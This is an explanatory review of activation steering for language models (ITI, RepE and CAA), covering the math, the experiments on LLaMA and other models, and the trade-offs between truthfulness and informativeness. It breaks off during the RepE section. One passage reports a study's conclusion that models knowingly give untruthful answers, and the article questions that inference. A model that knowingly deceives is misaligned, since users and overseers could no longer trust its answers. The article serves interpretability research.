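# Steering language models with linear vectors: ITI, RepE and CAA, and the difficulty of steering several attributes at once

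## Hidden states, directions and the idea of adding a vector

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves while it runs. A language model predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it, and to make each prediction it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states or activations. To steer the model, an operator adds another list of numbers, the steering vector, to some of these hidden states. This changes neither the prompt nor the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. A suitable vector makes the output show more or less of some attribute, such as truthfulness, refusal or conciseness.

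Three methods from 2023 set the pattern for later work. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) derives the steering vector from small classifiers, Representation Engineering (RepE) from a principal component analysis of paired differences, and Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) from a plain average of such differences. People who deploy a model usually care about several attributes at once, which makes steering harder. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 130 papers and reported that steering for several concepts at once is less effective than steering for one and reduces the model's general ability more.

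Their survey describes the field as a pipeline with two steps, finding out how a model represents a concept and then using that knowledge to shift the representation on new inputs. They call the whole field representation engineering, which is confusing because one of the three 2023 methods has the same name. Other writers call it activation engineering or activation steering.

### From tokens to hidden states

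Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it looks up a row in a table, the embedding matrix, and that row is the token's first hidden state. Every hidden state in a given model has the same length, which is 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 1,600 in the largest, GPT-2-XL.

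The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, twelve of them in the small GPT-2. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and altering the internal parts of language models, write the work of one layer as two additions. With $h$ for the hidden states that enter the layer, and leaving out some rescaling steps as they do:

$$h_{\text{mid}} = h + \text{Attention}(h)$$

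$$h_{\text{next}} = h_{\text{mid}} + \text{FeedForward}(h_{\text{mid}})$$

Each block computes something from the hidden state and adds the result to it, so the hidden state at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. This running sum is called the residual stream.

The attention block moves information between tokens, using several attention heads that work in parallel. For a given token, a head computes a score for that token and each one before it, then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It takes the weighted average of a compressed version of those tokens' hidden states and expands the result to the full width of the residual stream. The block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. The feed-forward block handles each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible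 next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

The residual stream is a sum, so a vector from outside is added to it in the same way as the output of any attention head. Attention heads also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so changing one token's hidden state can affect every token after it.

### The formula

A hidden state of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A direction in that space is an arrow, also given by 768 numbers, whose length doesn't matter. The dot product $h \cdot v$ of a hidden state $h$ and a direction $v$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. When $v$ has length one, the dot product is how far $h$ lies along $v$.

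Steering in its basic form is one addition:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ is the steering strength and $h'$ is the hidden state that the rest of the network receives. Suppose hidden states had only three numbers, with $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, which has length one. Before steering, $h \cdot v = 1.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.6$. With $\alpha = 2$, the new state is $(3.2, -1, 2.1)$ and its dot product with $v$ is 3.6, which is higher by $\alpha$. With $\alpha = -2$, the state becomes $(0.8, -1, -1.1)$ and the dot product falls to −0.4.

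The shift's effect along any other direction depends on that direction's angle to $v$. The direction $(0.8, 0, -0.6)$ is at right angles to $v$, so the state's position along it stays at 1.3. The direction $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ overlaps with $v$, so the shift also changes the state's position along it, from −0.2 to 1.08, as an unintended side effect.

This is exact only where the vector is added. The later layers contain non-linear operations, so doubling $\alpha$ does not necessarily double the change in the text.

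### Where to add the vector, and how strongly

The effect of a vector depends a good deal on the layer where it is added. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) searched for vectors that would make the small GPT-2 produce a particular sentence, and scored the match between target and output on a scale up to 100. Vectors added at every step at layer 6 or 7 of the twelve reproduced the sentences perfectly. The score was 34 for vectors added at the embedding and below 7 for those added just before the output. They guessed that the embedding holds only low-level information, and that too little of the network remains after the last layer to process the change. Similarly, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports an intervention at layer 40 of a larger model, chosen partly because half the network comes after it.

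Within a layer, most methods add the vector to the residual stream. ITI instead adds separate vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads.

How strongly a model can be steered before its output starts to break down depends on which tokens the vector is added to. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four options on a Gemma and a LLaMA model, and sets a maximum strength for each by experiment. The maximum was 50 on Gemma and 80 on LLaMA when steering only the last prompt token or only the generated tokens. It was 5 on both models when steering every prompt token, and 3 when steering all prompt and generated tokens.

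A value of $\alpha$ means little by itself, because its effect also depends on the length of $v$. Some researchers rescale $v$ to length one, while others keep the raw difference between two hidden states, so that $\alpha = 1$ adds the whole difference. The sign of $\alpha$ sets whether steering is meant to strengthen or weaken the attribute, and a run with $\alpha = 0$ serves as a control. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that the right value varies with the concept and the prompt, and that people usually search for it by generating full responses at many strengths.

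### Why a direction might stand for an attribute

Adding the same vector to every input makes sense only if an attribute corresponds, at least roughly, to the same direction across many inputs. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a weak form, in which some features are linear, from a strong form, in which all features are, and finds much more support for the weak form. The weak form is enough for steering if the target attribute is one of the linear features.

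The oldest evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". For language models, the usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute from hidden states. If a linear probe succeeds on text it has not seen, the hidden states contain the information in linear form. But the later layers may not use that information, so changing it may not affect the model's output.

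Testing whether a direction can change the output requires adding the vector and seeing whether the output changes. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues argue in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) that a successful intervention is the stronger evidence because it shows that the model uses the direction, at least on the prompts they examined. A random vector of the same length is a sensible control. Networks tolerate small random disturbances fairly well, so an effect that only one particular vector produces is hard to attribute to disturbance alone.

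Different vectors can produce the same behaviour, so one cannot assume that a successful steering vector recreates a hidden state the model would naturally use. Subramani and colleagues ran their search from eight random starting points for each of 64 sentences, and for 63 of the sentences all eight resulting vectors worked. The eight vectors lay close together, and in a smaller test their average worked nearly as well. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines whether successful steering vectors recreate naturally occurring hidden states.

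Some evidence also counts against linearity. Wehner and colleagues cite a study that found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The evidence from models that play board games is mixed. Bartoszcze and colleagues consider these models' internal representation of the board highly non-linear, whereas Wehner and colleagues cite work that found a linear direction for the colour of each tile in a model that plays Othello. Perhaps failing to find a linear direction is only weak evidence that none exists.

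Superposition further complicates steering. A network seems to represent more features than its hidden states have dimensions by giving the features directions that are only nearly at right angles. Moving a state along one of these directions therefore also moves it slightly along others. Bartoszcze and colleagues warn that when several interventions are stacked, one may strengthen or cancel another.

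### The first steering vectors

The term "steering vector" comes from Subramani and colleagues. They kept GPT-2's weights frozen, started from a random vector, and adjusted it by gradient descent to maximize the probability the model gave to a chosen sentence. Each sentence needed its own search. They then averaged the vectors for 100 positive restaurant reviews and for 100 negative ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference to the vector of a single review could reverse its sentiment. At strengths of 0.5 and 1, "the desserts were very bland" came out unchanged, and at 1.5 the desserts were "very tasty". Changing a positive review to a negative one went less smoothly. A review that praised the taste became repetitions of "bitter taste" at 1.5, then produced "unpleasant" at 2.

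Turner and colleagues dropped the search. Their method, Activation Addition, needs only a contrast pair, meaning two inputs that differ, as far as possible, only in whether they show the attribute. Their standard example is "Love" and "Hate". The method pads the shorter prompt with spaces, runs the model on both, records the hidden states at a chosen layer and subtracts the second set from the first, token by token. It then multiplies the difference by a strength and adds it to the hidden states at the start of the user's prompt. GPT-2-XL ordinarily continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the Love–Hate vector added it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

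That example is the most compelling of three completions, and the authors tried various contrast pairs before they found ones that worked. The measured results are less striking but also show that steering has an effect. At the best layer, a vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL mention them in over 90% of completions, against about 2% without it. In a test on film reviews, run on the newer LLaMA-3 for a revision of the paper, steering raised the share of negative reviews that the model continued in a positive tone from 42% to 67%, but it also raised a measure of disfluency from about 6 to 15. Some attempts failed. Pairing "Love" with an empty prompt instead of "Hate" had no useful effect, and a weddings vector at strength 100 produced broken sentences.

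Prompting and fine-tuning are the obvious alternatives to steering. Prompting takes less work than steering and needs no access to the model's internals, but adding or removing a word is a discrete change, whereas $\alpha$ can be varied continuously. Fine-tuning changes the weights and takes more work than steering, but Turner and colleagues doubt that steering can match it at teaching new skills. They also tested whether adding their vector has the same effect as adding a word to the prompt. Putting the word "weddings" in front of a sentence improved GPT-2-XL's predictions on wedding texts about as much as the vector did, but it made predictions on unrelated texts 13% worse, while the vector did them no harm. In the count by Wehner and colleagues, steering controlled the target better than prompting in 18 comparisons and worse in 7. Compared with fine-tuning, it did better in 18, worse in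 5 and equally well in 3. They caution that most of these comparisons come from papers proposing a steering method. On AxBench, a benchmark that compares several steering methods with prompting, prompting did better.

The weakness of Activation Addition is that it relies on a single pair of prompts. Any other difference between the two prompts, such as their wording or usual contexts, goes into the vector along with the attribute. Later researchers built pairs more carefully, for instance by giving one question two different answers or putting opposite instructions before it. Even then, the vector may capture something else. Wehner and colleagues observe that an instruction to be honest might bring out the model's representation of a user who wants honesty, rather than of honesty itself. ITI, RepE and CAA all start from many examples, which averages out accidental differences in wording but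 does not solve this problem.

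## Inference-Time Intervention: probes on attention heads

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) shifts the outputs of a few dozen attention heads so that a model answers questions more truthfully. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed it on Meta's LLaMA-7B and on Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They started from the finding that a probe on a single attention head could tell true answers from false ones with 83% accuracy. But the model itself answered only about 30% of the questions correctly, according to their Alignment Forum post of the same title. They concluded that the model may represent how likely something is to be true even while it produces falsehoods. The two figures are not directly comparable, because guessing would score 50% on the probe's task.

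### Finding the heads

"Truth" has a narrow meaning in this work because the data come from the TruthfulQA benchmark. Its 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, invite common misconceptions and span 38 categories. Each question has several true and several false reference answers, which Li and colleagues rearranged into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labeled true or false.

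Inference-Time Intervention runs the model on every question-answer pair, joined into one text, and records each attention head's output at the last token, where the head can draw on the whole answer. It records this output before the model expands it to the full width of the residual stream. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every pair yields 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers.

For each head they then trained a separate probe by logistic regression. If $z$ is the head's output and $w$ a list of 128 weights, the probe estimates the probability that the answer is true as

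$$p(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot z}}$$

ITI trains each probe on four fifths of the pairs and measures its accuracy on the remaining fifth. For many heads, the probe did no better than chance. The best head, the 18th in layer 14, reached 83.3%, and most of the informative heads were in the early and middle layers. ITI ranks all heads by this accuracy and intervenes only on the top $K$.

### The shift

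Each selected head gets a direction $\theta_i$ of length one. Li and colleagues measured how much the head's outputs normally vary along that direction, as a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and shifted the output by $\alpha$ such standard deviations. In the earlier notation, with $z_i$ for the output of head $i$ and $W_i$ for the matrix that expands it to full width, the attention block becomes

$$h_{\text{mid}} = h + \sum_i W_i\,(z_i + \alpha\,\sigma_i\,\theta_i)$$

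where $\theta_i$ is zero for every head outside the top $K$. The model repeats this for each token it generates.

Multiplying by a matrix is a linear operation, so the sum splits into two parts:

$$h_{\text{mid}} = h + \sum_i W_i z_i + \alpha \sum_i \sigma_i W_i \theta_i$$

The first two terms are the ordinary attention block. The last term does not depend on the input, so it is one constant vector per layer. An operator can compute it once and store it as a bias term, a fixed vector that the layer adds to its output anyway. ITI then adds almost no computation when the model runs. The first author, under the username likenneth, published *honest_llama2_chat_7B*, a LLaMA-2 model with the intervention already in its weights.

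ITI is therefore a case of the basic formula $h' = h + \alpha v$, applied at several layers, and the choice of heads only determines $v$. The version stored as a bias term also shifts the prompt tokens, whereas the reimplementation in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) edits only the newest token.

Li and colleagues chose $K = 48$ and $\alpha = 15$ after a search on 10% of the questions. The model still writes fluent text, even though fifteen standard deviations is far outside a head's normal range. The shift touches fewer than 5% of the heads, and LLaMA-7B's behaviour hardly changed even with shifts of 20 standard deviations in random directions. Li and colleagues reason that disturbing any one head rarely damages fluency or knowledge, while coordinated shifts in many heads can change a general tendency such as truthfulness.

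### Which direction the heads move in

ITI uses classifiers (probes) to choose which attention heads to steer. For most of the results in the paper, the steering direction for each head is its average output on true answers minus its average output on false ones (the difference of means). Li and colleagues also tried using the probe's weights as the direction and found that they worked less well.

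Their main score, true\*informative, is the share of answers that count as truthful multiplied by the share that count as informative. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models grade the answers, one for each property. On LLaMA-7B, with the best strength for each direction, the scores were:

| Direction | α | True\*informative (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 0.02 |
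| Contrast-Consistent Search | 5 | 33.4 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 42.3 | 0.27 |

Contrast-Consistent Search is an earlier method that looks for a truth direction without labels. KL divergence measures how far steering moves the model's next-token probabilities from their original values.

Steering along the probe's weights has a simple interpretation. To raise the probability that the probe assigns to "true", one can follow its gradient with respect to the head's output:

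$$\nabla_z \log p(z) = (1 - p(z))\,w$$

This always points along $w$, whatever $z$ is, so adding a multiple of $w$ amounts to one gradient step on a linear classifier. The step is certain to raise the probe's score, but not to make the model's answers more truthful. Li and colleagues conclude from the table that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text. (The two directions can differ when a head's outputs vary much more along some axes than others.)

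The difference of means probably does outperform the probe weights, but the size of its lead is less certain than it appears in the table. The lead is 7.5 percentage points, while the standard deviation of its score over five runs was 0.0495, or about 5 points if the scale runs from 0 to 1.

Li and colleagues also trained a second probe on each head, with weights constrained to be orthogonal to those of the first. In the best head, it still beat chance. They infer that truth occupies a subspace of several directions rather than a single one. If so, a shift along one direction changes only part of what the head represents about truth. But the second probe could also beat chance if true and false answers differed only by a shift along one direction and the first probe's weights were slightly misaligned with it, because the second probe could then detect part of that shift.

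### The scores of 2023

ITI roughly doubled Alpaca's score and raised Vicuna's by more than 20 points. Cross-entropy in the table below measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so higher values are worse.

| Model | True\*informative (%) | Truthful (%) | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 43.5 | 31.6 → 49.1 | 2.16 → 2.48 | 0.40 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 2.56 → 2.92 | 0.61 |
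| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 2.63 → 3.36 | 1.41 |

The Alpaca figures of 32.5 and 65.1 are true\*informative scores, though they are often reported as percentages of truthful answers, including in the paper's abstract. For Alpaca and Vicuna, Li and colleagues found the heads and directions using one half of the questions and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. For the LLaMA-7B row, they built the intervention from only 5% of the questions, so its score differs slightly from the 42.3 in the comparison of directions.

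Using only 5% of the questions allowed a fair comparison with few-shot prompting, which is limited by how many worked examples fit in the prompt. Few-shot prompting scored 49.5, ITI 43.5 and supervised fine-tuning 36.1. Combining ITI with few-shot prompting raised the score to 51.4, but an operator who could use the longer prompt would have gained most of the benefit without changing the model's internals.

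Choosing a subset of heads also helped. When Li and colleagues shifted all heads, their best score was 35.4. They also trained one large probe on the outputs of all heads together and shifted the individual numbers with the largest weights. This made 55.3% of answers truthful, compared with 45.1% from shifting whole heads. But many of those answers were uninformative, so the combined score was only 39.2, and cross-entropy rose to 4.01.

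"Inference-Time Intervention" also tested LLaMA-7B on three other benchmarks, using the directions and settings from TruthfulQA, to see whether the effect carried over to other kinds of questions. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). The model only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the only alternative was a plausible falsehood written by GPT-4. The gains are therefore weak evidence that ITI makes free-form answers more accurate outside TruthfulQA.

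### More truthful, less informative

As $\alpha$ increases, the true\*informative score, which multiplies the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones, first rises and then falls. Stronger steering keeps making answers more truthful, but it also makes the model reply "I have no comment" more often, which counts as truthful but uninformative. If 50% of answers are truthful and 90% are informative, the score is 45%. If stronger steering changes these to 70% and 60%, the score drops to 42% even though fewer answers are false.

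The published examples show a subtler form of the same problem. When asked which cities get more rain than Seattle, the unsteered model named New York and Miami and gave figures for each. The steered model gave only Seattle's rainfall. The paper lists this as a change from false to true, although the steered answer doesn't address the question.

This is an early case of two attributes in conflict. Li and colleagues built their vectors for truthfulness alone, but the vectors also reduced informativeness. Dividing the two scores in the table for each model gives the informative share. It fell from about 93% to 84% for Vicuna and from about 97% to 89% for LLaMA-7B, but by less than two points for Alpaca. The conflict also occurs outside ITI. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) proposes steering only some answers and adapting the strength to each, but informativeness on LLaMA2-7B-Chat still fell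 as the strength and the number of heads increased.

TruthfulQA may contribute to the effect. Its standard prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain, and includes an example of that reply. Li and colleagues left this prompt out when they recorded the heads' outputs. But "I have no comment" is also the reference answer to some questions, so a vector that separates true from false answers could partly be a vector for declining to answer, and their experiments don't distinguish the two.

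*Inference-Time Intervention* gives no rule for setting the intervention strength $\alpha$. It leaves the choice to users, who can raise $\alpha$ if they worry about falsehoods and lower it if they want helpful answers.

### ITI on newer models

ITI's 2023 scores came from models that started from a low base, and later researchers have mostly found smaller gains or none. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) reports smaller gains even on the original models, in a new run of ITI with the published settings and a different pair of grading models. True\*informative rose from 30.4 to 37.7 on Alpaca, roughly a quarter of the original gain, and from 38.2 to 49.3 on Vicuna, roughly half. The change of graders may not fully explain the difference, because KL divergence was also much lower than in the original, 0.14 against 0.61 on Alpaca, which suggests that the steering itself was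 weaker.

ITI has less room to improve models that already answer truthfully. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, reimplemented ITI on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and counted the answers that were both truthful and informative. The unsteered model scored 59.0, and ITI at its best strength scored 56.0. ITI raised truthfulness by 2 points but lowered informativeness by 4, the same trade-off as before. With only 100 questions, these differences could easily be noise, and Sun tried no strength above 5, so the result is better evidence against a large gain than for a loss. Asking the same model to reason step by step before answering helped far more, raising the score from 61.0 to 73.0 on 200 questions. Sun also found that results can depend heavily on the grader, since another method scored 1 point above no intervention with one grading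 model and 21 points below it with another.

ITI's vectors can also fail on a task that seems closely related to the one they were derived from. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested whether models would correct a false claim embedded in an ordinary request, such as a writing task. For Qwen3.5-9B, they chose 134 requests in which the model had not corrected the error, and ITI raised its correction rate from 0% to 12.7%. On LLaMA3.1-8B, ITI cut the correction rate from 39.6% to 20.1%, made the text more repetitive and halved the model's accuracy on a set of exam questions. A difference-of-means vector built from corrected and uncorrected versions of such claims raised Qwen's correction rate to 58.2%, but its exam accuracy fell from 77.6% to 61.0%. So a direction that separates true from false answers to trivia-style questions does not necessarily control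 whether a model corrects an error in a request.

ITI makes some newer models clearly worse on TruthfulQA itself. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model gives the correct option the highest probability. ITI improved three of the seven models listed, all three from the first two generations of LLaMA. It lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 38.6% to 36.7% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 40.2% to 24.5%. The paper suggests that the likely cause is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation. That can't be the full explanation, because Llama-3 also uses this design, and *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* reports a small gain for ITI on Llama3-8B by the same measure.

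A better-supported explanation is that the probes pick the wrong heads. Zhan and colleagues kept the difference of means as the direction but chose the heads with a non-linear model and scaled the shift in each head by its relevance. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their 48 heads had little overlap with ITI's, and steering them raised accuracy to 44.4%, whereas ITI lowered it to 24.5%. Another language model graded the answers, and both truthful and informative answers were more common than without steering. This suggests that at least part of ITI's trade-off comes from steering the wrong heads. Zhan and colleagues were evaluating their own method, and its training is much more demanding than fitting a linear probe. Still, tuning alone is unlikely to explain why changing the heads turned a large loss into a gain.

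Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, found a case where ranking heads by probe accuracy fails. They tried to make models obey a simple constraint, such as writing only in lowercase, without stating it in the prompt. To find the heads, they trained probes to tell questions with the instruction from the same questions without it. The distinction was so easy that between 643 and 745 of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads, depending on the constraint, scored 100% on the 40 validation examples, and ITI had to choose 48 heads from hundreds that were tied. Averaged over five constraints, the model steered with ITI succeeded 3.2% of the time, the same as the unsteered model, while CAA reached 38.0% and stating the instruction in the prompt reached 95.6%. ITI did better on some other tasks in the benchmark. On Gemma-2-9B, for example, it raised the share of correct first decisions about using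 a tool from 38.7% to 44.8%.

Cai and colleagues think the probes may have relied on the wording of the added instruction, which many heads would encode whether or not they help carry it out. On TruthfulQA, the probe on the best head reached only 83.3% accuracy, so accuracy could at least distinguish between heads. Cai and colleagues propose making the probes' task harder and ranking heads by how shifting their activations changes the output.

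## Representation Engineering: principal components of paired differences

Representation Engineering (RepE) looks for steering directions mostly without the true and false labels that ITI's probes need, and it uses a layer's full hidden state instead of ranking single attention heads. Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Representation Engineering* (October 2023) as a general way to read and control what a model represents, and tried it on honesty, power-seeking, emotion, bias and several other attributes.

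Representation Engineering calls its procedure for finding a direction Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain imaging. A researcher writes prompts that bring out the attribute, records the language model's hidden states on them, and fits a linear model to those states. In most of the paper's experiments, the linear model is a principal component analysis of the differences between paired states.

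### Prompts and hidden states

LAT treats concepts, such as truthfulness or risk, differently from functions, which are things the model does, such as lying or seeking power. For a concept, the operator places each example text, or stimulus, in a template that asks the model to consider how much of the concept the text contains. The template for truthfulness shows a question and an answer and breaks off after "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The model's next word would be its verdict, so the hidden state at the last token is a natural place to look for it. Let $h(x)$ be the hidden state at the last token of a text $x$ in a chosen layer, $T_c$ the template for concept $c$, and $S$ the set of stimuli. LAT then collects

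$$A_c = \{\,h(T_c(s)) : s \in S\,\}$$

When Zou and colleagues gave the model descriptions of pleasant and unpleasant situations without the template, LAT was much less accurate at telling which was better. The choice of token also matters, especially when a prompt contains a misleading hint from the user. On the 7B version of LLaMA-2-Chat, such hints cut LAT's accuracy on this task from 79.2% to 67.8% at the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% at the token for "happiness", the concept named in the template.

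For a function, the operator needs two opposite instructions. The template for honesty tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, and the same statement follows in both cases. LAT cuts this response off after each token in turn and records the last hidden state every time. With $q$ for the instruction, $a^k$ for the first $k$ tokens of the response $a$, and $T_f^+$ and $T_f^-$ for the two versions of the template, it collects

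$$A_f^{\pm} = \{\,h(T_f^{\pm}(q, a^k)) : (q,a) \in S,\ 0 < k \le |a|\,\}$$

A response of 40 tokens yields 40 contrast pairs, in which the response text is identical and only the instruction before it differs. Zou and colleagues record activations at every response token because the model must carry out the function each time it generates one. The responses usually come from ordinary instruction-tuning data unrelated to the attribute.

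### Why the signs alternate

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, called the first principal component. LAT applies it to differences between hidden states. For concepts, it divides the stimuli into pairs, often at random and typically between 5 and 128 of them, subtracts one hidden state from the other and normalizes the result. For functions, it subtracts the state under the reference instruction from the state under the experimental one and reverses the sign of every second difference:

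$$d_i = (-1)^i\,(h_i^+ - h_i^-)$$

The first principal component of these differences is the reading vector.

Zou and colleagues don't explain the alternating signs, but the reason lies in how PCA works. Before looking for the direction of greatest variation, PCA centres the data by subtracting the average of all points from each point. Suppose every difference $h_i^+ - h_i^-$ consists of a shift $\mu$ that all pairs share and a remainder $\varepsilon_i$ that averages to zero. The shared shift is what the operator wants to find. It is also the average, so centring removes it and PCA finds the main direction of the remainders. If half the differences have their signs reversed, the average is close to zero and $\mu$ survives. The variance along a direction $u$ of length one is then approximately

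$$(u \cdot \mu)^2 + \text{Var}(u \cdot \varepsilon)$$

and a direction close to $\mu$ has the most variance as long as the shared shift is large compared with the remainders.

If four differences in two dimensions are $(3, 1)$, $(3, 1)$, $(3, -1)$ and $(3, -1)$, they all share a shift of 3 along the first axis. Centring subtracts their average, $(3, 0)$, and leaves only the second coordinates, so the first principal component is $(0, 1)$, at right angles to the shared shift. Flipping the signs of the first and third differences gives $(-3, -1)$, $(3, 1)$, $(-3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. Their average is zero and their variance is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so PCA returns $(1, 0)$, the direction of the shared shift.

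Random pairs of unlabelled stimuli don't need this correction, because about half of them already go from more of the concept to less, which has the same effect as reversing signs.

The alternation is easy to leave out by mistake. *Two bugs in repeng*, a blog post by bamdad, describes one case in repeng, a library for building steering vectors this way. The positive prompt was always "Tell me about oceans." and only the negative prompt varied. At every layer, PCA's vector matched the first principal component of the negative prompts alone, so it had almost nothing to do with oceans. PCA vectors from two halves of the data agreed poorly, at about 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while difference-of-means vectors reached about 0.98.

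Alternating the signs of the differences also matters when comparing methods. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, define RepE as the first principal component of the plain differences. They note that if every pair differed by exactly the same vector, this component would be undefined, because centring would leave no variance. That is correct for their formula, but with alternating signs the same data would give exactly the direction of that vector. RepE scores low in their experiments, which may be partly because the signs were not alternated.

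Even with alternating signs, if the pairs vary more in some incidental feature, such as length or topic, than in the target attribute, PCA gives a reading vector that follows that feature. Zou and colleagues report that this happened in a small fraction of runs on question-answering benchmarks, where they used few examples, and that accuracy in those runs was much lower than average.

### Choosing the sign and the layer

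A principal component has no preferred sign, because the data vary as much along $-v$ as along $v$. LAT therefore computes the dot products of a few labelled examples with the reading vector, and flips the vector if higher values mean less of the attribute. It also computes a separate reading vector for each layer and keeps the layer that classifies validation examples best. In one test on TruthfulQA, Zou and colleagues used 50 unlabelled examples from a science quiz to find the direction and 25 labelled ones to choose the sign and layer. They call the method unsupervised, but only the step that finds the direction works without labels.

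With so few examples, choosing the layer is a weak point. In one setting, Representation Engineering used the same six questions to find the direction and to pick the layer, and the 13B chat model reached 54.2% on TruthfulQA. The best layer in hindsight would have given 64.2%.

These percentages refer to MC1, a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA in which each question has one true answer. The standard procedure selects the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. LAT instead selects the answer whose hidden state has the highest dot product with the reading vector. Depending on the stimuli, this raised the score from 31.0% to between 55.0% and 58.9% on the 7B model, and from 29.9% to between 65.9% and 69.8% on the 70B model. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models represent the truth internally and are often dishonest, meaning that they knowingly give a different answer.

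The scores support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The standard procedure compares the probabilities of whole sentences, and a model can give a familiar phrase a higher probability than a true one without intending to deceive. Part of the gain is also possible without access to hidden states. The 70B model scored 59.2% when Zou and colleagues asked it to rate each answer's truthfulness in words.

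It is unclear how much PCA itself contributes. LAT averaged 82% on six language tasks, against 69% for Contrast-Consistent Search, the earlier method for finding a truth direction without labels. But the forum post *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* cites an earlier comparison of the two methods on the same contrast pairs, in which the first principal component reached 69.2% and Contrast-Consistent Search 71.2%. LAT's lead therefore probably comes more from its templates and its choice of token than from PCA.

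### Three controllers

As with ITI, the best direction for reading an attribute was not the best for changing it. In a test on the concept of utility, the weights of a logistic regression were the most accurate direction for reading the concept but had almost no effect on the model's output. Zou and colleagues therefore evaluate control separately, with three kinds of "controller".

The simplest controller is the reading vector $v$ itself, multiplied by a strength and added to the hidden states at several layers. Its main drawback, according to Zou and colleagues, is that it pushes the hidden states in the same direction whatever the input, which they suspect makes it less effective. Some later methods adapt the shift to the input for this reason.

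Their alternative is the contrast vector, which the model computes afresh for each input. It processes the input $x$ under two opposite prompts, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and takes the difference at each target layer $l$:

$$c_l(x) = h_l(T^+(x)) - h_l(T^-(x))$$

Both the direction and the length of this contrast vector can change with the input. If all the vectors are computed in advance, a change at an early layer spreads to later layers and weakens the effect of the vectors computed for them. Zou and colleagues therefore modified the earliest target layer first, computed the contrast vector for the next one with that change in place, and continued upwards. On the 7B model they changed every third layer from layer 8 onwards, with a strength of 0.25. The method took more than three times the computation of normal use, because the model had to process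 each input under both prompts as well as in its ordinary form.

Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) moves this cost into a short period of training. It builds on low-rank adapters, a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. The original weight matrix $W$ stays frozen, and training adjusts only a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices $P$ and $Q$. A hidden state $h$ that enters the adapted matrix comes out as

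$$(W + PQ)\,h = Wh + PQ\,h$$

so the added term depends on $h$, unlike a fixed steering vector. LoRRA attaches such adapters to the attention weights and trains them to imitate steering. For each training text $x$ and target layer $l$, it computes a target state from the frozen model:

$$t_l(x) = h_l(x) + \alpha\,c_l(x) + \beta\,v_l$$

The training loss is the distance between this target and the adapted model's hidden state, summed over the target layers and counted only on the response tokens. For honesty, Zou and colleagues set $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0$, so the adapters learned from contrast vectors and not from the reading vector. Training took 40 to 80 steps on generic instruction data. Merging the adapters into the weights afterwards lets the model run at its normal speed.

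A later paper, *Representation Tuning*, similarly trained vectors for honesty into a model's weights. This had a stronger effect than adding the same vectors while the model ran.

### Three operations

Zou and colleagues use three operations to combine the chosen controller with the hidden state. One is addition, the basic steering formula $h' = h + \alpha v$, where the strength $\alpha$ can be positive or negative.

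Sign-dependent addition, which they call piece-wise, moves the state further in whichever direction along $v$ it already points:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\text{sign}(h \cdot v)\,v$$

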